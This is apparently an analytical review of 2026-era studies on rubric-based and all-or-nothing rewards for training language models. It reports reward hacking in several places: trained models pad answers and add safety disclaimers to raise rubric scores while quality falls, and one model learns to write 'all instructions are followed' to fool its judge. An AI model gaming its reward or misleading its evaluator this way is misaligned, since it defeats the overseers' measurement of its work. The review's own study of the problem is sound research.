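Open-ended answers have no unit tests, so a judge model usually checks them against a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Two studies from 2026 found that training on this reward can raise the rubric score while making the answers worse, but they disagree about the cause.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to what the rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, then had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness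 rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

To look for a reason, they sorted almost 13,000 rubric criteria from 500 prompts into two classes. Presence-based criteria, which carried 90.2% of the weight, are met when the answer includes something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria, which carried 8.6%, are met when the answer is free of something, such as false statements or invented details. Over training, the rate of meeting presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also became almost three times as long.

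With those weights, avoiding errors added little to the reward. The gain on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points. If the model had then failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

This is mainly a poor choice of criteria, because no way of combining verdicts can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. An all-or-nothing reward would also have been impractical, because the rubrics average about 26 criteria per prompt and a model that meets fewer than half of them would almost never meet them all.

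The evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out. They did not test whether training on a rubric with more absence-based criteria improved the answers, and they ran each setting with a single random seed. The same trained model showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Its score on presence-based criteria rose from 40.6% to 49.3% and its score on absence-based criteria stayed at about 71%, while overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

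### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead, and tests this by keeping the criteria fixed and changing only how the reward combines them. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, without burying it in other text.

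Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers then divided each checklist into two to five groups without changing the wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Appropriateness ended at 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss, and coverage rose slightly to 33.8. Each figure is a mean of three runs, and every grouped run scored higher on appropriateness than every run that used the sum. Other changes had much less effect. Halving the limit on response length gave an appropriateness score of 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria gave 25.3.

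This is the most direct evidence here that an average can do harm by giving different responses similar credit. Several minor additions can outweigh the urgent decision in the sum. Larger groups would not correct this, because the sum is the wrong objective.

Most of the loss remained after grouping, and the choice of criteria mattered about as much as grouping did. In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table gives appropriateness with and without this criterion. In the second row, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The third row is ProRubric, the paper's own method, which rewrites each group of criteria as one description and adds a sentence on what would make an answer fail it.

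| How the reward combines the criteria | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Changing the combination gained 9 to 11 points, and adding the criterion gained 6 to 8. Making both changes gained nearly the sum of the two, so the two explanations are compatible. The added criterion has an unfair advantage because it rewards nearly the same thing that the appropriateness score measures. Even with both changes, the trained models still scored about 10 points below the untrained one.

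The results do not favour a single all-or-nothing reward for the entire checklist. Giving partial credit within each ProRubric group, on a four-level scale, produced an appropriateness score of 36.3, about the same as yes-or-no credit. The benefit therefore seems to come from judging related criteria together rather than from requiring that all of them be met. Merging the entire checklist into one description with a single yes-or-no verdict again left appropriateness about the same, at 36.9, but lowered coverage from 35.0 to 33.5. About two thirds of the groups of sampled responses then had identical rewards and gave no gradient, so the reward was sparse again.

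The measured fall in appropriateness under the weighted sum depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above and agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other. It was 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the one used in training, and 19.3 points with a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, which also scored the grouped criteria higher than the weighted sum.

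The damage also varies by subject. On a common set of four general criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria recovered the whole loss in the run tested. In science it recovered only 2.6 points, and ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5 on average. The science criteria require substantive steps, such as a particular derivation, so a model can't meet them just by mentioning a topic. The paper doesn't establish why appropriateness rose in writing, but suggests that models trained on writing may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

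## Experiments on which reward trains better instruction following

Experiments that train the same model with an all-or-nothing reward and with an averaged reward give conflicting results on which is better for instruction following. In a study from Meta, the all-or-nothing reward did 4.5 points better. The averaged reward did slightly better in the baselines reported by Zhang and colleagues, while the all-or-nothing reward mostly did better in those reported in *Rubrics to Tokens*. These two papers used the same three models and training prompts, so something else must explain the difference.

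### Meta's comparison on AdvancedIF

*Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AdvancedIF benchmark and compared three rewards on Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's large models. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by experts. A single prompt contains at least six instructions in 402 of them, instructions carry over from earlier turns in 736, and instructions come from a system prompt (the standing text a developer puts before a conversation) in 507. The table gives the percentage of full successes, which are all that count towards the score.

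| Reward in training | Complex prompts | Earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Averaged | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid (half of each) | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

In the first version of November 2025, the hybrid row lists an average of 55.7, but its three figures average 52.8. The number 55.7 also appears in the row's first column, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. If the printed average is right, the first figure should be 64.3. If the first figure is right, the hybrid reward came last instead of in the middle, and there is less support for the paper's suggestion that stricter rewards work better.

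The averaged row also looks odd. Compared with the starting model, it drops 10.9 points on complex prompts and gains 13.4 on earlier turns. Every other model in the paper, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other versions of Maverick, scores higher on complex prompts than on earlier turns. The two scores may have been swapped. Swapping them back would leave the average at 53.6, but the all-or-nothing reward would then lead in all three categories instead of two.

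This affects the size of the lead, because the reported averages weight all categories equally, although they differ in size. Weighting by the number of conversations reduces the lead from 4.5 points to 2.0 if the figures are correct as printed, and increases it to 5.0 if they were swapped. The standard error of the weighted difference is about 1.7 points, treating the two models' results as independent, so a lead of 2.0 could easily be due to chance.

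He et al. call the comparison preliminary and offer two explanations for its result. One is that the all-or-nothing reward matches how the benchmark scores responses. The other is that the averaged reward may be noisier, because the judge can be wrong about each criterion. The second explanation is doubtful because, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows, independent errors average out across a rubric. In the earlier calculation with a 5% error rate, the averaged reward ranked a perfect response above a near miss more often than the all-or-nothing reward did.

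Judge errors that the policy can trigger are more likely to be a problem. Early in the project, the model learned to write sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. He and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of Maverick as the judge, which raised F1 agreement with human labels from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and other artifacts and one against responses that break off mid-sentence.

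Those two criteria have much more effect under the all-or-nothing reward, where failing either one reduces the reward to zero. When the reward is an average over ten criteria, failing one lowers it by 0.1, so a boast that convinces the judge that two other criteria are met still raises the reward. He and colleagues report that the added criteria solved the problem, but all-or-nothing was their default reward. The averaged run may have had weaker protection, which would lower its score for a reason largely unrelated to sparsity or ambiguity.

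### The same training prompts, with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues and *Rubrics to Tokens* each compared the two rewards as baselines for a new method. Both trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on HiR-16K, a set of 16,969 prompts with about seven constraints each. Code checks 62% of the constraints and a judge model checks the rest. Both papers sampled eight responses per prompt and used the same learning rate.

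Zhang and colleagues used REINFORCE++ and made five passes through the data, while *Rubrics to Tokens* used GRPO for 500 steps with a batch size of 64, which is at most two passes.

The table gives the percentage of full successes on the three benchmarks the papers share. IFEval tests simple instructions that code can check, IFBench tests unfamiliar kinds of constraint, and MulDimIF varies the type and number of constraints.

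| Model | Benchmark | Zhang and colleagues: all-or-nothing | Zhang and colleagues: averaged | *Rubrics to Tokens*: all-or-nothing | *Rubrics to Tokens*: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 77.6 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 68.2 |
| | IFBench | 25.3 | 26.6 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| | MulDimIF | 76.3 | 77.6 | 66.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| | IFBench | 31.1 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 28.2 |
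| | MulDimIF | 72.2 | 73.5 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 85.0 | 85.8 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| | IFBench | 34.1 | 36.9 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| | MulDimIF | 78.3 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 |

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the averaged reward scores higher in all 9 of these pairs, and in 17 of 21 when their four other benchmarks are included. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the all-or-nothing reward scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, and in 9 of 12 when AdvancedIF, the paper's only other benchmark, is included.

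These counts make both results look firmer than they are. The 21 pairs come from six training runs, and a run that goes well by chance can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. Even if the two rewards were equally good, all three models would favor the same one a quarter of the time. Across the seven benchmarks, the averaged reward leads by an average of 0.6 points for Llama and 0.8 for each Qwen model. The largest lead in any single pair is 2.8 points.

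In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the all-or-nothing reward led by an average of 4.3 points across four benchmarks for Llama-3.2-3B, 2.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Qwen3-4B. On AdvancedIF, it was 1.3 and 1.2 points better for the two Qwen models and 1.0 worse for Llama. These results from smaller models therefore give little support to the lead that He and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

The rest of the training setup can matter more than the reward. On MulDimIF, Llama scored 76.3 in one paper and 66.8 in the other after all-or-nothing training, and 77.6 and 56.9, respectively, after averaged training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, changing the reward never changed a score by more than 3 points.

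### The averaged run that became unstable

The largest gaps in *Rubrics to Tokens* come from a single run, Llama-3.2-3B with the averaged reward. Partway through training, the accuracy of the model's sampled responses fell sharply as the randomness of its token choices, its distance from the reference model, and the share of tokens on which an update hit GRPO's limit all rose quickly. The resulting model scored 68.2 on IFEval, down from 70.6 before training, but its MulDimIF score rose from 35.4 to 56.9.

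*Rubrics to Tokens* attributes the instability to reward ambiguity, because the run stayed stable when the paper's method added token-level credit to the same averaged reward. But Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with an averaged reward, which was ambiguous in the same way, and got some of their best baseline results. Accuracy on some MulDimIF problems fluctuated throughout training, but the run did not collapse. The all-or-nothing reward was also stable in both papers, even though it gives the same score to far more patterns of verdicts than the average does.

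Ambiguity may have added noise to the failed run, but it isn't enough to cause a collapse. Zhang and colleagues' setup had a small KL penalty, for instance, whereas the objective printed in *Rubrics to Tokens* has none. A second averaged run with a different random seed would show whether the collapse was typical. Without one, the 9.9-point gap on MulDimIF is better evidence that averaged training can fail under some settings than that it usually does worse.

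### A weak model that did well on all-or-nothing scores

In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the all-or-nothing reward had its largest lead on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B. If sparsity were the whole problem, a weak model should suffer most from this reward, because it seldom earns any. Llama-3.2-3B started at 35% on MulDimIF, compared with 51% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56% for Qwen3-4B, though it started slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-7B on IFEval and AdvancedIF.

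Most of that lead comes from the averaged run doing badly on IFEval and MulDimIF, where the all-or-nothing reward is ahead by 8 and 10 points. On IFBench it is ahead by 0.3 points, and on AdvancedIF it is behind. It would be more accurate to say that averaging hurt Llama the most than that Llama was unusually good at learning from rare rewards.

The all-or-nothing runs still worked, probably because full success was never very rare. If Llama had succeeded 35% of the time on every training prompt, 97% of its groups of eight would have contained both successes and failures. At the 22% it scored on IFBench, the share would have been 86%. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the actual shares were lower, but a model at this level still gets plenty of gradient. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the all-or-nothing reward raised Llama's score on MulDimIF from 35.8 to 76.3.

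These experiments compare the two rewards on models that already succeed fairly often, so they don't test reward sparsity. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the averaged reward's lead is about the same for all three models, so it shows no trend with ability within that range.

### Algorithms, judges and benchmarks

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, whereas REINFORCE++ divides by that of the whole batch, so GRPO inflates small differences between averaged rewards. It can make a full-sized update from a group whose responses differ only by one doubtful verdict. This could explain both the weaker results with averaged rewards in *Rubrics to Tokens* and the unstable run.

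The earlier probability model and the code experiments count against this explanation, because both suggest that the division helps the averaged reward more than the all-or-nothing reward. Neither instruction-following paper varied only the algorithm, so normalisation remains a plausible guess.

Averaging won in the runs with five passes through the data and lost in those with at most two. This difference in training length doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. If partial credit mainly speeds up early progress, as it did for code, averaging should have won in the shorter runs.

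Judges can also change what a model learns. In *VerIF* (2025), the reward rose faster during training when a language model judged every constraint than when code checked the hard ones, possibly because a language model is easier to fool. When training used only the constraints that code can check, the reward grew little and the trained model did much worse. But the two papers compared here used closely related judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 for Zhang and colleagues and DeepSeek-V3 for *Rubrics to Tokens*, and these checked only 38% of the training constraints, so the judge is unlikely to have reversed the result on its own.

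He and colleagues' other explanation was that a benchmark that counts only full successes favours a reward that does the same. This is reasonable, since in the earlier example the policy with the higher average never fully succeeded. But it doesn't fit the results in the other two papers. Zhang and colleagues scored all seven benchmarks by full success, and the averaged reward still won on most of them. *Rubrics to Tokens* also reports the share of constraints met on three benchmarks. The averaged reward directly trains for this measure, but the all-or-nothing reward won six of the nine comparisons, including four of the six that didn't use Llama.

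Chance remains a plausible explanation for these differences. None of the three studies reports repeated training runs with different random seeds. Zhang and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each trained model, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. In the Lua experiments of Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, three comparable runs with an all-or-nothing reward differed by about 3 points on one benchmark. Variation of that size could account for every difference in Zhang and colleagues' paper and nearly all of those for the Qwen models in *Rubrics to Tokens*.

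The test scores in *Rubrics to Tokens* may be noisier than the paper implies. The paper reports averaging five responses per test prompt, but all 12 of the full-success scores for the two rewards on IFEval and IFBench correspond to whole numbers of prompts, such as 70 and 71 out of 294. An average of five responses would do so only about one time in five, so these scores look like results from single responses. If so, the 0.3-point lead with Llama on IFBench is a difference of one prompt. The 3.7-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B is 11 prompts, roughly one standard error if the two models' results are independent.

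Repeating the runs would be feasible but would take a lot of compute. A 500-step baseline run of Qwen3-4B took 1,393 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s, so three runs with each of the two rewards would take about 8,400 GPU hours.

### A denser reward in Light-IF

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Light-IF*, give the clearest report of an all-or-nothing reward hindering a model's training. They compared this reward, which they call sparse, with a dense reward that gives partial credit, using a version of Qwen3-1.7B already trained on worked examples. With the sparse reward, the training score rose slowly and accuracy on held-out prompts fluctuated without improving. With the dense reward, both rose quickly and smoothly. The training scores aren't directly comparable because only the dense one includes partial credit, so the gap in held-out accuracy is stronger evidence.

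The dense reward is a weighted sum rather than a plain average. It gives between 0.02 and 0.20 for each constraint met, depending on the type, and a further 1.00 if the response meets all of them. For example, a response gets 0.20 for having the right number of sentences and 0.02 for starting with the required words. A response that meets every constraint therefore scores over 1 point more than any response to the same prompt that misses one or more.

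The effect of such a reward depends on whether the group contains a full success. If it doesn't, only the partial credit varies and the reward acts as a weighted average, but if it does, the bonus dominates. The hybrid reward that He and colleagues tested works in much the same way. For the four lift repair notices, the hybrid gives GRPO advantages of −0.61 each for A and B, −0.26 for C and 1.48 for D, so training moves the model away from C, as it does with the all-or-nothing reward. Without D in the group, the hybrid gives the same advantages as the average, and training moves the model towards C.

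*Light-IF* thus supports adding partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward, but doesn't show that an average can replace it. The hybrid result on AdvancedIF doesn't support even adding partial credit, because both versions of its average fall below the all-or-nothing score. The two results come from models of different sizes. Maverick started with 51% full successes on AdvancedIF and needed partial credit less than a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

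The evidence from *Light-IF* is also limited to training curves from one model, with no benchmark scores for the model trained on the sparse reward. Reinforcement learning for the paper's 1.7-billion-parameter models lasted only 130 steps in total, and an early lead for partial credit can fade, as it did in the code experiments. Wang and colleagues had also removed prompts on which another model never succeeded. The sparse reward's poor result is more striking because no prompt was impossible, but a smaller model may still be unable to solve some of the prompts that the other model could.

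### Longer lists of constraints

The direct comparisons used fairly short lists of criteria. HiR-16K has about seven constraints per prompt, and the three AdvancedIF categories average between six and ten criteria per conversation. Some recent training sets use much longer lists. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each, and used the share of criteria met as the reward. A model that met each of 40 criteria 80% of the time, independently, would meet all 40 about once in 7,500 attempts, so an all-or-nothing reward would give it almost no training signal.

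*ScopeIF* (2026) gives credit in even smaller steps by measuring how badly a response violates each constraint, so missing a word limit by five words earns more than missing it by fifty. If these scores were simply averaged, several near misses could outweigh a constraint that the response fully meets, so *ScopeIF* limits the total partial credit to less than the value of one constraint. Meeting one more constraint then always raises the reward, and partial credit only separates responses that meet the same number. If 40 constraints make full success too rare to train on, the practical choice is between kinds of partial credit, which the experiments on shorter lists did not compare.

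## Getting a first signal out of failed responses

The models in those comparisons already met every constraint fairly often, so the all-or-nothing reward had some successes to reinforce. A model that never fully succeeds has to learn from its failed responses. One way is to give partial credit for a while and then withdraw it. Another is to shorten the instruction afterwards, so that a failed response becomes a correct answer to an easier request.

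### Partial credit as a warm-up

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried temporary partial credit on programming puzzles that their model could not solve. The puzzles belong to DELTA, a benchmark they built, and follow the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen solutions in its earlier training. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a colour to the end. In the HAS puzzle family, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

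Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 742 puzzles, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 programs per puzzle. An all-or-nothing reward, given only when a program passed every test, produced no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed brought quick progress, but this levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then used the share of tests only as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The rate of full success stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

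The levelling off probably occurs because a program can earn a fair score without looking for the sequence. If it accepts every tape, it passes every test whose correct answer is "accept", much like the Lua programs that printed "0".

Partial credit can also outweigh the reward for a rare correct program. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes every test, eight pass 70% of them and seven pass 50%. Under averaging, the correct program gets an advantage of 2.6 and the eight get 0.49 each, 3.9 in total. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the correct program gets 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a correct program. The other 624 push the model towards partial solutions under averaging, but leave it unchanged under the all-or-nothing reward, because this setup had no KL penalty.

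### The long wait before the climb

Sun and colleagues call the sudden climb "grokking", a term for when networks memorise their training examples and only much later begin to generalise. They describe a moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but the curve could have the same shape without such a moment.

In the one-parameter model of Bay and Yearick, a tiny success rate $p$ slows learning twice. The number of groups that contain a success is proportional to $p$, and so is the effect of a given parameter change on $p$. The success rate therefore grows roughly as

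$$\frac{dp}{dt}=c\,p^2,\qquad p(t)=\frac{p_0}{1-c\,p_0\,t},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate and $c$ depends on the learning rate and the group size. Half of the wait is over before $p$ has doubled even once, so the curve looks flat until shortly before it shoots up. The wait is proportional to $1/p_0$. A warm-up that raises the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would shorten it a hundredfold, although both rates look like zero on a chart. The lower bound that Razin and colleagues proved for their linear model has the same form, since $\sigma^2\approx p$ when successes are rare.

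In another experiment that fits this account, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. They used the all-or-nothing reward from the start because the model could already solve some of the basic problems. Success stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%. So a model that occasionally succeeds at the start can improve suddenly without partial credit.

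Failing all 128 attempts at a puzzle doesn't prove that a model's success rate is zero. If Sun and colleagues measured this on their 100 test puzzles, a model with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have failed all 12,800 attempts about 28% of the time. The warm-up may have raised a very low success rate rather than made an impossible task possible.

### Why the warm-up made no difference on ordinary code

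The same two-stage plan brought no lasting gain in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The most likely reason is that the models in that paper could already solve many of the ordinary programming problems, so a warm-up could do little to speed up the first success. On the HAS puzzles, a first success without one might have taken longer than any practical training run.

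The difference between an initial success rate of zero and a small one is probably a matter of degree. Sun and colleagues report that 100 steps of partial credit also made training faster and steadier when the model's initial success rate was small but above zero. The formula predicts this benefit, and predicts that it shrinks as the initial rate rises.

A very low starting success rate is only part of the explanation. Training with partial credit solved few of the ordinary programming problems that all-or-nothing training left unsolved. The HAS puzzles all follow one template, so a correct program for one sequence helps a lot with finding programs for the others. Hard competition problems often each need a different idea, so a first success on one may help little with the next. Sun and colleagues make a related point about mixed training sets, where each hard problem comes up too rarely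 for its few successes to accumulate.

The warm-up also failed on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, but no response passed every test for a puzzle.

Sun and colleagues tried easier puzzles as an alternative to partial credit. They trained the model on basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. After training on REGEX, which also involves finding patterns in the tape, the model learned to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles. Its success rate stayed low after training on COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers. Prakash and Buvanesh similarly found that only some easier versions of their graph task taught skills that carried over. With partial credit, researchers don't have to choose the right easier task, but they need tests that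 a failing program can sometimes pass.

Two other changes made the climb start earlier. In one, Sun and colleagues saved correct programs and put up to three of them back into the group when the same puzzle came up again. In the other, they also showed the model its failed tests and let it continue writing. Reusing old programs slowed the final convergence, and adding feedback made training less stable. Both changes train the model on text it would not have produced from the prompt alone.

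### Rare successes and graded rewards

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting success rate more directly. They trained several models to produce one particular film quote. Under the sparse reward, a response scored only if it contained the exact quote, and it lost up to half its score for extra text. The dense reward was one minus the normalized edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quote, divided by the length of the longer text.

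The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the quote.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |

The dense reward made a difference only in the middle of this range. Qwen2-7B produced the quote often enough at the start to learn from either reward, while Qwen3-8B, which never produced it in 10,000 samples, learned from neither. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the starting model, but their table supports a narrower claim. Qwen3-1.7B started by producing the quote in 0.48% of samples, which gave it a 46% chance of producing it at least once in 128 attempts, so it would have passed the test that Qwen3-4B failed on the HAS puzzles.

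Clay and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the models on the quote before reinforcement learning. These copies gave the exact quote more often after training on the sparse reward than on the dense one, probably because a near copy earns almost the full edit-distance reward. This is a reason to withdraw partial credit once a model succeeds often enough to learn without it. At a success rate of 48.8%, about 99% of groups of eight would give a gradient under an all-or-nothing reward.

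A second experiment used one competition problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 117, in 3.9% of attempts. Training on correctness alone raised this to 10.2%, and training with credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A judge model looked for five milestones worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct answer earned 1. Clay and colleagues gave later milestones more credit because equal credit for each step might teach the model to stop early with a decent score.

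The gain is large, but the reward was designed for this one problem, and the model was trained and tested on it. A response that answers 118, the result of forgetting to subtract one duplicate, earns 0.6, the most possible without the correct answer. Clay and colleagues also tried the dense reward on a version of the model that they had first trained away from the correct answer. Its reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never answered correctly. They interpret this as a sign that it relearned the intermediate steps, but a bare guess of 118 would earn the same reward.

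### Ranking failures with a reward model

Mathematics problems seldom come with separate tests for each step, but a reward model can still rank failed solutions. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between responses to predict which is better. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine its scores with a checker's yes-or-no verdict in a method called HERO. They rescale the scores separately among the passing and the failing responses to a prompt. If $u$ is the rescaled score, from 0 for the lowest in its class to 1 for the highest, the reward is

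$$R=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the response fails,}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, failures get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and successes get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. No failure can outrank a success, but a group with only failures still produces a gradient. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $\alpha$ in that group, so the small range limits the reward model's influence only when the group contains a success.

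Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check easily. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 48.2 before reinforcement learning, 58.3 after training with the checker alone, 56.4 with the reward model alone and 62.0 with HERO. Adding the two rewards without rescaling them by class gave at most 58.7.

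Training on problems whose answers are hard to check is closer to starting with no reward, because the checker rarely passed any response. Training with the checker alone gave an average score of 47.4, slightly below the starting score. The reward model alone gave 55.1 and HERO gave 56.8, so most of HERO's improvement over the checker came from the reward model.

But some of those zeros were mistakes by the checker. Tao and colleagues had selected problems on which a generated answer failed the check, either because it was wrong or because its format was unexpected. On a separate set of awkward answers, the same checker accepted only 68% of the correct ones. HERO may therefore have given credit to correct solutions that the checker had rejected, as well as ranking wrong ones, and its results provide little evidence about a model that never succeeds.

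Relying on a reward model is also risky. In a run that trained on the awkward problems using only the reward model's score, that score kept rising while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. HERO ties the ranking to the checker's verdicts, but the checker can't guide the ranking within a group in which every response fails.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards on a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. This weight should have no effect, because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any factor they share. But Tao and colleagues report that the weight added 1.2 points on the easily checked tests and 3.8 on a set of 250 problems that are hard to check. Unless they left out the division, those gains indicate how much their results vary by chance.

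### Changing the instruction to fit the response

Partial credit and reward models both change the score of a failed response. Hindsight Instruction Replay (HiR), the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the instruction instead. For each instruction in a training batch, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes six responses, each of which gets the all-or-nothing reward.
2. HiR picks two of the failures, favouring those with high entropy and those that meet more constraints. If there are fewer than two failures, the policy writes more responses.
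3. For each chosen response, HiR deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction.
4. The response meets everything in the shortened instruction, so it gets a reward of 1 for that instruction.
5. The policy trains on the six original pairs of instruction and response and on the two new ones.

In the lift repair example, response A met only the length limit and the phone number requirement, so its shortened instruction asks for a notice to tenants about the repair, under 100 words, with the phone number. A is a full success on that instruction, and B is a full success on one that asks for a friendly tone and no bullet points. Using two instructions preserves the difference between A and B, which averaging loses.

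A's original pair stays in the batch with a reward of 0. If no response in the batch fully succeeds at its original instruction, a quarter of the rewards are 1, all from shortened instructions, and the batch's rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Leaving aside the KL penalty, REINFORCE++ gives A an advantage of 1.73 for the shortened instruction and −0.58 for the original one. Without the new pairs, every advantage would be zero. The objective averages the six original pairs and the two new pairs separately, so each new pair has three times the weight of an original pair.

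Training on the new pair is off-policy because the policy wrote A in reply to the original instruction rather than the shortened one. HiR divides each token's current probability under the shortened instruction by its earlier probability under the original. If this ratio is well above 1, the usual limit on updates stops the token from becoming more likely.

To choose which failures to reuse, HiR computes

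$$F(y)=\sum_t H_t+\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{constraints met}}{\text{constraints in total}},\qquad \lambda=2\times1.05^{\,s},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's choice of token $t$ and $s$ is the training step. The intention is to favour varied responses early on and more complete ones later. Because the formula sums entropy over tokens, it also favours long responses at the start. With seven constraints, meeting one more adds only about 0.3 to the score at the first step, while the entropies of two long responses can differ by much more. By step 150, it adds over 400, and the choice depends almost entirely on how many constraints each response meets. The average thus returns as a way to select responses, although it no longer sets their reward.

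A long response that meets none of the constraints could be chosen early and rewarded as an answer to the task with the constraints removed. Zhang and colleagues found that responses did not get longer during training, so this doesn't seem to have caused obvious problems.

### A preference over instructions

Zhang and colleagues also rewrite the objective as a sum of two preferences:

$$\underbrace{\alpha_1\,\pi(y^w\mid q)-\beta_1\,\pi(y^l\mid q)}_{\text{between responses}}+\underbrace{\alpha_2\,\pi(y^r\mid q')-\beta_2\,\pi(y^r\mid q)}_{\text{between instructions}},$$

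averaged over instructions and responses. Here $q$ is the original instruction and $q'$ the shortened one, $y^w$ is a success, $y^l$ a failure that HiR does not reuse, and $y^r$ a failure that it does. All four coefficients are positive. The first part favours successes over failures on the same instruction. The second makes A more likely after the instruction it satisfies and less likely after the one it doesn't, which Zhang and colleagues argue helps the model identify the constraints it missed.

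The proof mostly sorts the terms of the objective by the sign of their advantage. It leaves out the limit on updates, treats all tokens in a response alike and assumes that failures always have negative advantages. It also keeps a factor of the response's probability that should have cancelled when the proof changed the sampling distribution. The formula is therefore useful for describing which pairs training makes more or less likely, but it is not an exact objective.

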